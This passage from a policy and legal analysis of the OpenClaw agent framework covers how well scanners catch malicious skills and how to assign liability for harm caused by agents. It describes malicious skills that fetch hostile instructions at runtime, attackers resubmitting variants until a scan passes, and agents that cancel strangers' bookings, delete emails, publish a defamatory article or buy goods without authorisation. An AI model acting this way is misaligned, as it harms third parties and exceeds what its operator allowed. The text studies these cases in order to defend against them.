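Yang and colleagues tested accuracy directly in November, starting with ClawHub's published audit reports on about 84,000 skills. SkillSpector had reported at least one finding of low severity or above on 91.4 percent of them, and AI-Infra-Guard on 55.2 percent. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8 percent. Nobody thinks nearly half of ClawHub is malware, so an operator learns very little from such a warning.

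The researchers then ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, some from public registries and some written for testing. They checked the labels of the registry skills by hand and left out ambiguous cases. The results below are for the scanners behind ClawHub's checks and the best scanner overall. The ranges show how much a scanner's results varied with the AI model it used.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly blocked |
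|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector with an AI model | 69–94% | 7–22% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 80–88% | 7–14% |
| skill-vetter, which no registry in the study used, in its best version | 93.0% | 6.3% |

The researchers didn't test ClawScan's final decision, so none of these figures is ClawHub's error rate. A reviewer that combines several sources may do better than any one of them.

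Many false alarms occurred because the scanners could not distinguish legitimate use from abuse. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it, which is a normal way to log in. The misses are more worrying because the AI-based scanners often detected the malicious part and then dismissed it. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a relevant finding in 324 of its 412 misses. In many of these cases, its stated reason was that the files contained no harmful code, but the attack was an instruction to fetch the code from somewhere else.

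Verdicts also changed between identical runs. Across three runs on 129 skills from public registries, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3 percent of the skills and SkillSpector on 57.4 percent. An attacker who can submit slightly different versions of a skill may only have to keep submitting until one passes.

### How a rare threat swamps reviewers

In the test, 96 percent of the skills blocked by the best version of skill-vetter were malicious. That figure would be much lower on a real registry such as ClawHub, because malicious skills made up 60 percent of the test set but are probably a tiny share of the skills on ClawHub.

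Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 300 are malicious, roughly the proportion ClawScan found. Suppose also that its scanner catches 93 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 6 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 279 | 5,982 | 6,261 |
| Not flagged | 21 | 93,718 | 93,739 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about one flagged skill in 22 is malicious. If the registry blocks everything flagged, it removes nearly 6,000 harmless skills to stop 279 malicious ones. If people check the flags first, they have 6,261 skills to read. Li and colleagues took about two person-months to label 3,428 flagged cases and some smaller samples. They were looking for coding mistakes, not malice, but at that pace the 6,261 skills would take one person nearly four months, and new versions would keep arriving. A company could easily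 staff this, but a group of volunteers might not manage it. A reviewer who has just approved 21 harmless skills may also stop checking carefully, as an operator may when clicking through an agent's permission requests.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last few bad skills. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless skills instead of 6 percent, reviewers would have 1,276 flagged skills to read, and more than one in five would be malicious. This seems achievable. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the mistakes they had found, the number of wrongly blocked skills fell from about 66 to about 9 out of 150 with one AI model, and the scanner also missed fewer malicious ones.

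Requiring several scanners to agree before blocking a skill would work poorly. If ClawHub had blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged in May, it would have stopped at most 14 of the 206 that ClawScan judged malicious, because SkillSpector flagged no more than 14.

### What app stores do differently

Apple charges developers $99 a year and uses both people and software to review every app and update. In 2021, during its court case with Epic Games, it reported about 500 reviewers and 100,000 submissions a week, which works out to 12 minutes per submission in a 40-hour week. Apple rejected more than 1.9 million of 7.7 million submissions in 2024. Google, which charges a one-time fee of $25, blocked 2.36 million apps from its Play store that year and banned more than 158,000 developer accounts. These figures come from the companies themselves and don't measure how many harmful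 apps got in.

Some harmful apps get through vetting. In 2015 attackers circulated a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools, and developers unknowingly used it to build some 2,500 infected apps, which about 128 million people downloaded from the App Store. Platon Kotzias and colleagues studied 12 million Android devices and found that Google Play supplied 87 percent of all installations and 67 percent of the unwanted ones. An app from Play was therefore much less likely to be harmful than one from elsewhere, but most harmful apps still came from Play because nearly everyone uses it.

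Browser extensions are a closer comparison, because an extension can read what its user reads. Google reviews them too, but Sheryl Hsu and colleagues found in 2024 that extensions containing malware stayed in the Chrome Web Store for 380 days on average. Koc and colleagues point to a similar problem with Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, where developers could change how an add-on worked after Amazon had approved it.

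App stores have two advantages over ClawHub. Phones isolate apps from each other, so a bad app that passes review still can't read everything on the phone, while a skill normally has whatever access the agent has. Stores also know more about their publishers. Even a light check can help, such as the one GitHub does before an organisation can sell an app in its marketplace. GitHub confirms that it can contact the organisation, and that the organisation uses two-factor authentication and controls its web domain (GitHub, *Applying for publisher verification for your organization*). ClawHub's publishing guide describes no check of a publisher's real identity, though ClawHub does stop people from labelling their own skills "official" or "verified".

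An identity check would have made it much harder to upload hundreds of skills from a few throwaway accounts, but it would do less against stolen accounts. In November the security company AIR found 20 genuine developers' projects carrying malware that an attacker had added with a stolen login, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

### The cost to openness

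Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 in April. It is unlikely to have grown that fast with an annual fee and a queue for human review. In March it had 17,130 authors, many of whom presumably wanted to share a solution to some small problem of their own. A fee, a passport scan or a wrongful block would deter many of them, but a criminal who expects to steal cryptocurrency wallets can justify paying $99.

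People may also leave a strict registry for a laxer one. SkillsMP, another site, indexes more than four million skill files and ran no scanner when Yang and colleagues surveyed the field. A third site, skills.sh, displays the results of three outside security audits, and in late November it was still listing a malicious skill that had passed all three.

A sensible middle course would be for ClawHub to keep its automated checks for everything, and require proof of identity and human review only for skills that many people install or that handle email, passwords or money. Someone who publishes a little-used recipe converter would notice no change. Reviewers would have far fewer skills to read and could focus on those that could do the most damage. Attackers could still publish a harmless skill, wait for it to become popular, and then make it harmful in an update, so each update to a reviewed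 skill would need the same review.

### Whether a registry that vets takes on liability

US law may reassure any registry that fears that checking skills makes it responsible for the harmful ones it misses. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a platform generally isn't liable as the publisher of what others post, even if it screens the posts. Congress passed the section in 1996, reversing the rule from *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). In that case, a New York judge held that an online service could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because the service screened what users wrote.

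Section 230 has protected a store that approved a malicious app. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people who had lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app sued Apple for letting it into the App Store. A federal appeals court held that section 230 barred their negligence claim. The court did not apply section 230 to their claims about Apple's own safety statements, but those failed for lack of detail. ClawHub would have a good chance of winning a similar case, but the "Pass" on a skill's page is ClawHub's own statement, not the publisher's. A registry that promised safety would take a much bigger legal risk than one that only ran a scanner. OpenClaw avoids such a promise by telling users that its audits "are not a guarantee".

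OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* also tells users to report flaws in a skill's code to the skill's publisher, because ClawHub doesn't maintain or patch that code. ClawHub does accept reports about bugs in its own scanning and moderation, and OpenClaw's *Security* promises public disclosure if a platform failure lets malicious content reach users. This division of responsibility is fair for ordinary bugs, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a skill that ClawHub marked "Pass" steals an operator's passwords.

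In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for illegal material it doesn't know about, but the service must act quickly once it finds out. A service doesn't lose this protection just because it checks material voluntarily. The EU's new product liability rules can also make an online marketplace liable, but mainly when consumers buy from traders there and the site gives the impression that it is the supplier. These rules wouldn't normally cover a free skill from a hobbyist.

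Under the EU rule, it is hard to decide when a registry knows that a skill is harmful. If a security company reports a password-stealing skill and the registry leaves it up for a month, the registry has little excuse. A scanner's flag is much weaker evidence of knowledge. SkillSpector flagged 91.4 percent of ClawHub's skills for at least one issue, and if a court treated each flag as knowledge, the safest course for a registry would be to stop scanning.

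## Would security duties on volunteer maintainers make the software safer?

Supporters of legal security duties expect that volunteer maintainers would choose safer defaults and fix flaws sooner if they faced legal consequences for neglecting security. Critics expect some maintainers to quit, publish anonymously or move out of the law's reach, while people keep using their software. If OpenClaw's maintainers left, the many people running copies of it might have nobody to send them fixes.

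### The EU's middle course

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security requirements for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that the draft could make it financially liable for any product containing Python code. The final text gives such organisations, which it calls open-source stewards, lighter duties.

| Role | Main duties | Penalty |
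|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Assess risks, ship secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, provide security updates (normally for at least five years), report attacks | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source steward | Keep a written security policy, see that developers handle vulnerabilities properly, cooperate with authorities, report some attacks | No fines, but authorities can require corrective action |
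| Individual contributing to someone else's open-source project | None | None |

The recitals call the stewards' rules "light-touch and tailor-made". Stewards support software that other people profit from, and a fine would often come out of the small budget that pays for security fixes.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The stewards' reporting duty is in Article 24, which has no earlier start date, so on a literal reading it begins then too. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change how companies report incidents, but not these dates.

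The OpenClaw Foundation would probably count as a steward. The Act defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products "intended for commercial activities" and keeps them viable. The Foundation exists to look after one program, OpenClaw, and companies such as Tencent and Z.ai already build services on it. The Foundation could argue that OpenClaw is a personal assistant and not meant for business, but version 2.0 added shared sessions for teams. OpenClaw wrote "We are not selling anything here" when announcing that version, but if the Foundation started charging for the software, it could become a manufacturer instead.

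An individual can't be a steward under the Act, so a programmer who gives away a weekend project and earns nothing from it has no duties. OpenClaw was in that position the winter it became famous. A similar project launched in 2028 could attract a huge following before anyone was required to write a security policy for it.

Even as a steward, the Foundation would have to change little. It already publishes a security policy, accepts vulnerability reports and releases fixes, and the requirement for secure default settings applies only to manufacturers.

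### Hundreds of vulnerabilities

By late April, a public database listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities, with over 100 rated "high" severity and over 10 rated "critical", according to IMDA. A critical flaw could let a remote attacker easily take over a system without logging in. IMDA said newer releases had fixed many of the flaws. SecurityWeek saw no grounds to criticise the project's recent attempts to improve security, but found that security failings still dominated the news about OpenClaw.

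Other counts differ widely. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, reported just over 100 vulnerabilities in May, with 41 rated high and 5 critical. Not every advisory, or notice about a flaw, gets an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but that doesn't explain why IMDA's catalogue count is so much higher than Pirch and colleagues'. The two presumably used different databases or cut-off dates.

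None of these numbers is a good measure of how careful the maintainers are. The first 73 advisories in Suwansathit and colleagues' count came from a coordinated audit, so they reflect a deliberate search for flaws. The security company AISLE said in February that it had become the largest source of OpenClaw disclosures. A neglected program can have no advisories if nobody audits it. The count also depends on how researchers divide a problem into advisories. OpenClaw's filter for dangerous commands accounted for 77, which Suwansathit and colleagues trace largely to the mistaken assumption that software can tell what a command will do from its text.

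The flaw counts are also a poor measure of danger. They include flaws that the maintainers fixed within days and leave out risks that OpenClaw treats as part of the design, such as running commands without approval. The cancelled gym booking and Summer Yue's deleted emails would therefore not be counted. The time between a report and its fix and the share of operators still running a vulnerable version would be better measures of both care and danger.

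### The defaults in version 2.0

On 31 August 2026, the day after version 2.0 came out, the technology news site The Register published a review titled *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire*. It criticised the release for leaving the sandbox off and storing secrets such as passwords and access keys unencrypted. It concluded that the project had made installation easier without "bringing security by default along with that accessibility".

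The project acknowledges both points in its documentation. Turning the sandbox on for everyone would make OpenClaw harder to use. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the standard sandbox needs a separate program called Docker, and attempts to install extra software inside the sandbox fail because it has no network access. Many newcomers would probably conclude that OpenClaw was broken.

OpenClaw already has a compromise setting, called "non-main", that runs the operator's own chats directly on the computer and puts group chats and channels in the sandbox. Making this the default would restrict the agent in many conversations where other people can give it instructions, while leaving the operator's private chats as they are. It would not protect an operator who asks the agent, in a private chat, to read a malicious email.

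OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* explains that file permissions protect the database of stored secrets, and recommends a password manager such as 1Password to anyone who needs more protection. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* also recommends encrypting the whole disk. Encryption would protect the secrets if a laptop were stolen while switched off, but an agent on a running laptop can normally open the database unless the agent is in the sandbox.

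A feature that lets the agent use a password without seeing it would help more. Version 2.0 has one for commands the agent runs through the Gateway. The agent gets a placeholder, and a separate program swaps in the real secret only when the request goes to an approved website. This is close to what IMDA recommended in May, but OpenClaw leaves it off by default.

The release did improve security in other ways. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, an approval now applies only to the exact command and session it was given for, and operators can limit a session to read-only access. The notes list more than 100 bug fixes for approvals and permissions. However, existing sessions keep their old permissions until somebody changes them. A later release also loosened a default, and OpenClaw warned people who run several agents on one installation that, unless they set limits, agents with the right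 tools could now read other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts.

The maintainers fix many flaws without any legal duty, so a duty to handle vulnerabilities properly would mostly require what they already do. A duty to ship secure defaults would change more, because maintainers generally don't choose restrictive defaults when those would make the software harder to use. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes that duty only on manufacturers.

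### The cheapest fix and the emptiest pocket

The maintainers can change a bad default more easily than anyone else, but a legal penalty works only on people who have something to lose.

Suppose a flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing $5 million of harm, and fixing it would take work worth $10,000. The expected harm is $500,000, so the fix is worth making. A company that would have to pay for all the harm has a strong financial reason to fix it. A volunteer with savings of $50,000 can't lose more than that, so their expected loss is only $5,000, half the cost of the fix. Economists call such a person "judgment-proof". Raising the penalty to $50 million would not change the volunteer's expected loss, because they would still have only $50,000.

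Volunteer maintainers can also quit more easily than a company can abandon a product, because they would lose a hobby and perhaps some reputation rather than revenue. If a security duty frightens them enough, they are therefore more likely to resign than to fix the software.

This calculation leaves out pride, friendship and concern for users, which are the main reasons many volunteers fix anything. It also treats the maintainer as one person, but version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, according to OpenClaw. It would make little sense to hold someone who corrected one translation responsible for the sandbox, so any duty should fall on the people who control releases and defaults.

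### How maintainers have reacted so far

There is little direct evidence on how maintainers respond to legal duties, because the Cyber Resilience Act's main rules haven't taken effect. Many maintainers also don't know about the rules. *Unaware and Uncertain*, a Linux Foundation survey published in 2025, found that about 62 percent of respondents knew little or nothing about the Act.

Security rules on code-sharing sites offer some indirect evidence. In July 2022 the Python Package Index, the main public library of Python code, announced that maintainers of its most popular packages would have to use two-factor authentication, which adds a second check at login. One maintainer, Markus Unterwaditzer, deleted his package and uploaded it again to escape the requirement. This removed old versions that other people's software relied on, and he soon stopped maintaining the package. But he was an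 exception, and when GitHub introduced a similar rule in 2023, it reported that about 95 percent of the contributors affected had complied.

These cases suggest that most volunteers will accept a duty that takes a few minutes and has an obvious purpose. They are much weaker evidence about whether volunteers would accept a duty to write risk assessments or answer regulators within 24 hours.

In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component widely used in business software. The volunteers who maintain it released a fix within weeks of the first private report, then several more as people found further problems. A year later, about a third of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to Sonatype, the company that runs the main repository of Java packages. A stricter duty on the volunteers would not have made the users who were still downloading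 them update.

The xz case shows how pressure on a volunteer maintainer can make software less safe. Lasse Collin, who maintained this compression tool, had described it as an unpaid hobby project and mentioned his mental health problems. Accounts that were probably fake complained about his slow progress, and he gradually gave more control to a helpful newcomer, who added a back door. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in 2024 after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. Legal deadlines could push more exhausted maintainers to accept help from strangers, and an attacker would be willing to do the compliance paperwork.

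OpenClaw's maintainers have also had trouble keeping up. By mid-February, 3,400 proposed code changes were waiting, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. In an early version of the project's security policy, the maintainers described OpenClaw as "a labor of love" with no budget to pay for reports. In another version, they ask anyone reporting a flaw for the exact lines of code, a working demonstration and proof of real impact, and warn that they may close incomplete reports. This saves them time, but they could miss a genuine flaw reported by someone who can't write the demonstration.

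### Paying for security, or making companies do it

Paying maintainers avoids the risk that security duties would drive volunteers away. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company whose business was paying maintainers, paid maintainers were considerably more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security practices. Tidelift had an interest in that finding, and the difference may arise because sponsors prefer projects that are already well run. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, has paid for work on Log4j.

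OpenAI has given OpenClaw financial and technical support since February, but version 2.0 was still released with the sandbox off by default. Funding can give maintainers time for work they already want to do, but it doesn't make them choose a safer default that they believe will annoy users unless the funder requires it.

Paid audits have a similar limit. OpenClaw received another 150 advisories in the last 12 days of February while its maintainers were still merging fixes from the first audit, Suwansathit and colleagues report. The project had too few people to repair the flaws being found, so an audit budget should also pay for repairs. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar programs and concluded that well-established techniques from operating systems could address many of their weaknesses. A rich sponsor does not guarantee a sound design, though. Nvidia's NemoClaw, one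 of the four programs, shared some basic design flaws with the others.

Demanding security duties are best placed on companies that make money from the code. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds OpenClaw into a product must check the components it uses. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell whoever maintains that component and share the code for any fix it writes. Volunteers can then get fixes as well as bug reports. Many manufacturers don't contribute this way now. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 46 percent said they passively relied on open-source projects for security fixes.

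However, the Act may not cover some hosted agents. It applies to products and the remote services they depend on, but a company that offers OpenClaw only through a website may be selling a service instead. The EU's separate cybersecurity rules for service providers might then apply, though they exempt many small firms.

Making companies responsible also does little about OpenClaw's own defaults. A manufacturer has to share its fix for a flaw, but turning on the sandbox in its own product is only a change of settings, so the manufacturer can leave the free version as it was. People who download OpenClaw at home would still get the maintainers' settings.

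## Can an injured person find, prove and collect?

Every view of who should pay assumes that the injured person can identify a defendant, prove what happened and collect the money. If the claim fails at any of these steps, the victim bears the loss and the defendant has little reason to be more careful. For example, if an agent causes $2,400 of harm but only one victim in 50 gets paid, the operator can expect to pay an average of $48, which gives them little incentive to spend an afternoon on safety settings.

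An invented case shows where claims fail. A physiotherapist rents a treatment room by the hour through a booking site that lacks the same check as the Melbourne gym's site did. Another user of the site tells an OpenClaw agent to get the room for Saturday. The agent cancels the physiotherapist's booking, and she has to turn away patients who would have paid her $2,400.

### Finding the operator

At first the injured person knows only that her booking is gone. The site's logs may show which account sent the cancellation, but privacy law gives the site good reason not to give a member's name to anyone who asks, so she will probably need a court order to get it.

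In England and several other common-law countries, she could apply for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, which requires a business that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose who did it. The applicant normally pays the business's costs at first. In the United States, she could usually sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to let her subpoena the site.

American courts are more cautious about identifying an unknown defendant who is sued over speech. Under *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey decision that influenced courts in many other states, the claimant must try to notify the anonymous author, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the claim against the author's right to speak anonymously. Someone in Scott Shambaugh's position might well pass this test, because he could point to specific errors. But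 many states give claimants only a year to sue for defamation.

The order may produce only an email address and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Finding the name behind the IP address takes another subpoena to the internet provider, which may have deleted its records by then. MJ Rathbun's operator had given the agent its own accounts, so the email address might not have identified the operator.

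Shambaugh investigated without a court's help. He collected the agent's public GitHub activity using a method a reader had sent him. The activity showed that the agent had published the article eight hours into its 59-hour run, but not who operated it. Shambaugh also asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique code and then post it from one of the agent's accounts, to prove they controlled it. The operator eventually came forward voluntarily and anonymously. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, a public record of the case, lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

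A model supplier may be a better source for the operator's identity, because its customers usually pay by card. But the physiotherapist doesn't know which company's model cancelled her booking. A supplier could search its stored text for the booking number, if it still has the text and a court lets it look through other customers' conversations. If the operator runs an open-weight model at home, no supplier has a record.

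### Registering agents

Shambaugh wants rules that make AI agents identifiable and their owners traceable, and that platforms are required to enforce. The simplest version would work like a number plate. The agent would show an identifier, and a registrar would hold the operator's name and disclose it only under a court order. The physiotherapist would then need only one order to get the name.

The main objection to a register of everyone who runs an agent is privacy. The register would be valuable to thieves and some governments, and a journalist or a person hiding from a violent partner has good reason to stay off it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a partial answer, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. An operator could prove to a website that they had registered without telling it their name. The registrar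 would still need some way to connect that proof to a person, or the register would not help the victim.

Enforcement is harder. Police can see that a car has no number plate, but a website often can't tell whether an agent or its operator is using a logged-in browser. OpenClaw's licence also lets anyone remove a registration feature from the code. Otsuka and colleagues point out that operators can run copies of an agent in many places at once, so an identifier can't single out one copy unless it is tied to particular hardware. Some agents already publish "agent cards" describing who operates them, but operators write these themselves and can lie. When work passes through several agents, no standard ready for general use lets every service trace the permission back to a human.

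Compulsory registration would therefore cover mostly honest operators. That has some value, because honest people can be careless and cause accidents, but those who use their own accounts are usually traceable already. Registration would help most with agents that have their own accounts and post publicly. Platforms could make many of those traceable without a national register. GitHub's terms already make a human responsible for an automated account and require a valid email address. A platform could ask for stronger proof of identity when an account posts for 59 hours without a break.

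### Which records survive

Even if the physiotherapist finds the operator, most of the evidence is on the operator's computer, and some of it doesn't last long. The table lists the default retention periods from OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* and *Logging*, and the records that other parties hold.

| Record | Who holds it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The request that cancelled the booking | Booking site | The site overwrites its old logs, or never recorded the sender |
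| Transcript of an ordinary conversation with the agent | Operator | OpenClaw normally archives it after 30 days, but the operator can destroy it |
| Transcript of a scheduled task run in its own session | Operator | OpenClaw deletes it after 24 hours |
| Runtime log, the software's running record of events | Operator | OpenClaw deletes it after 24 hours |
| Text sent to and from the model | Model supplier | The supplier deletes it on its own schedule |
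| The skill's files | Operator and registry | The publisher changes or removes them |

The runtime log may not last even a day. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) warns that the computer clears the log's default folder at every restart. It advises operators to move the log to a permanent folder and to keep the logging controls where the agent can't change them. Keeping the records longer creates a privacy risk, because they may contain private messages from the operator's friends.

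An operator who restarts a laptop before hearing about a claim can lose evidence without doing anything dishonest. Yao's proposal to hold missing logs against whoever controlled them goes further than current American law. Federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party meant to keep them from the other side. Automatic overnight deletion is unlikely to meet that test. The physiotherapist could demand in writing that the operator preserve everything, but only once she knows who the operator is.

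### Tracing the cause

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what an OpenClaw agent leaves behind. They installed a February version on a virtual machine, saved a copy of the disk after each action, and compared the copies to see which files had changed. The richest source was the conversation transcripts, which contained the operator's messages, each tool the agent used, the input it gave the tool and the result. If a tool call is in the runtime log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. Under the default settings, an investigator would have to reach the files within a day to make that comparison.

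With a full set of records, the physiotherapist could learn a lot about why she lost the room. If the operator wrote "cancel whoever has it", the operator is plainly to blame, but if the message was only "get me the room on Saturday", the agent chose how to get it. She would also need to check who wrote each message, because when an agent gives part of a job to a helper agent, its instructions appear in the helper's transcript as though a user had sent them.

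The agent might instead have been following a rule it had added to its own instructions. The transcript records edits the agent makes with its file tools, but not edits a person makes in a text editor. If a line in the instructions has no matching edit in complete transcripts, the operator probably wrote it. Such transcripts could have shown whether MJ Rathbun or its operator wrote the combative lines in the agent's personality file.

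A bad skill can leave traces too. The session records may list the available skills and where their files were stored, so an investigator can compare those files with the registry's copies. If the skill downloaded new instructions during the run, the transcript may still contain them after the publisher has changed the original.

The model's part is the hardest to establish. The transcript shows which model the agent was using, including any change partway through, but OpenClaw doesn't keep the exact text that the model received at each step. Some suppliers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that even fuller reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. Repeating the request won't settle it either, because the agent doesn't always respond the same way. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, it sometimes scheduled a job and sometimes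 edited its list of periodic tasks. Repeated tests can show how often a model cancels strangers' bookings, which is useful evidence of a defect, but not what happened on a particular day.

This uncertainty weakens claims against model suppliers and skill authors more than claims against operators. The physiotherapist can argue that the operator was careless to let any agent cancel bookings without approval, whichever part of the agent failed. To win against the supplier, she has to show that the model was at fault.

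### When the loss is only money

Even if she has the operator's name and a perfect transcript, she may not get her $2,400. She has lost income without suffering an injury or damage to her property, and common-law courts generally don't award compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. One reason is that a single accident can cost a huge number of people money.

In the 1972 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin*, contractors cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal damaged in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches it could have melted. In 2019 California's highest court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes.

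There are exceptions. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), Australia's High Court let potato growers recover lost sales after a company supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm. Their own crop was healthy, but a quarantine rule barred it from a valuable market. The company knew about that risk, and the growers couldn't protect themselves. The physiotherapist could make a similar argument, since she couldn't protect her booking and there aren't many other claimants. She might also have a contract claim against the booking site, though its terms may limit her compensation to the price of the room. The patient who loses a place in a surgery queue is in a better position, because negligence law readily compensates physical injury.

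Many losses are also too small to pursue. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), the report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 on eggs without authorisation. California's small claims courts hear individuals' claims of up to $12,500, normally without lawyers. That kind of court would suit the physiotherapist once she knows whom to sue, but finding out could easily cost more than she lost.

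Operators who sue a supplier over their own losses may also lose because they were partly at fault. Haykel notes that four states and the District of Columbia bar a negligence claim if the claimant was even 1 percent at fault. An operator who typed in a card number or left approvals off would find it hard to show that they were not at fault at all.

### What insurance covers now

Insurance could pay when the operator can't, but an ordinary home policy covers few of these losses. American homeowners' policies typically cover accidental injury to other people and damage to their physical property. That might help the surgery patient, but it would not normally cover the physiotherapist's lost income or a neighbour's deleted files. Defamation is usually covered only by an optional extension or a separate umbrella policy. Home policies also generally exclude business activities.

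Some commercial insurers are becoming less willing to cover this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A freelancer whose insurer adopts one could have liability insurance that doesn't cover harm caused by the agent answering clients' emails.

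Other insurers sell AI cover. Yao mentions a product that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched for small businesses in March 2026. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also arrange cover for businesses that build or use AI. These products are not aimed at a private person running free software at home.

The actuary Li explains why insurers struggle to price this risk. After an accident, there is little record of what the agent did, and the agent may behave differently the next time. Insurers therefore have trouble both judging whether a claim is genuine and predicting how many claims there will be.

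### A rough premium

The arithmetic of a premium is simple if somebody supplies the numbers. These are invented:

| Type of claim | Operators causing one each year | Average cost | Expected cost per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1 in 500 | $4,000 | $8 |
| Serious injury | 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | $5 |
| Total | | | $13 |

If the insurer needs 35 percent of the premium for expenses and profit, it has to charge $13 ÷ 0.65, or $20 a year. Most operators could afford that. But if serious injuries are ten times as common as assumed, the premium rises to about $89.

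Nobody knows how often these agents cause accidents. There is no reliable count of operators, no general duty to report accidents, and victims often can't tell that an agent was involved. News stories show only that accidents happen. Models also change so quickly that last year's claims may not reliably predict next year's.

Claims might also arrive all at once. If 300,000 operators each paid $20 a year, the insurer would collect $6 million annually. If a faulty update made 5 percent of their agents each cause a $4,000 loss in one weekend, the claims would total $60 million, or ten years of premiums.

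### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Legislators could require operators to buy insurance, as most countries do for drivers. Car insurance is enforceable partly because governments register cars and police can stop them on the road. Without a working register of agents, many careless operators wouldn't buy the insurance. Requiring commercial hosts to insure the agents they sell would be easier, but it wouldn't cover agents that people run at home.

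Haykel considers a no-fault fund, which pays victims without deciding who was to blame. The American programme for vaccine injuries works this way and has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a hybrid that pays when the responsible party can't or won't, then tries to get the money back.

The physiotherapist could claim from such a fund without finding the operator or proving carelessness. She would still have to show that an AI agent, rather than a human member or a fault in the site, had cancelled her booking. Without that requirement, the fund would also have to cover booking errors that no AI agent caused.

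Haykel sees other difficulties. The fund would need the accident figures that nobody has. Developers with safe systems might stay out of a voluntary fund to avoid subsidising the rest, and developers who knew the fund would pay might spend less on safety. Haykel suggests a federal incident-reporting programme and small trials in well-defined areas, such as unauthorised payments above a minimum amount by financial agents.

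Haykel's fund would draw on industry contributions, which doesn't suit volunteers who earn nothing from their software. A compulsory charge on model suppliers and commercial hosts would be more practical, because they already bill customers for usage. Operators who run open-weight models at home would pay nothing, but their victims could still claim. Britain accepts a similar unfairness on the roads, where insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers.

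A fund that tried to recover its money from careless operators would also leave them some reason to take care. It would have to identify them first, but it could afford court orders that aren't worth seeking for a single $2,400 claim, and it might notice that 40 claims from different cities all traced to one account.
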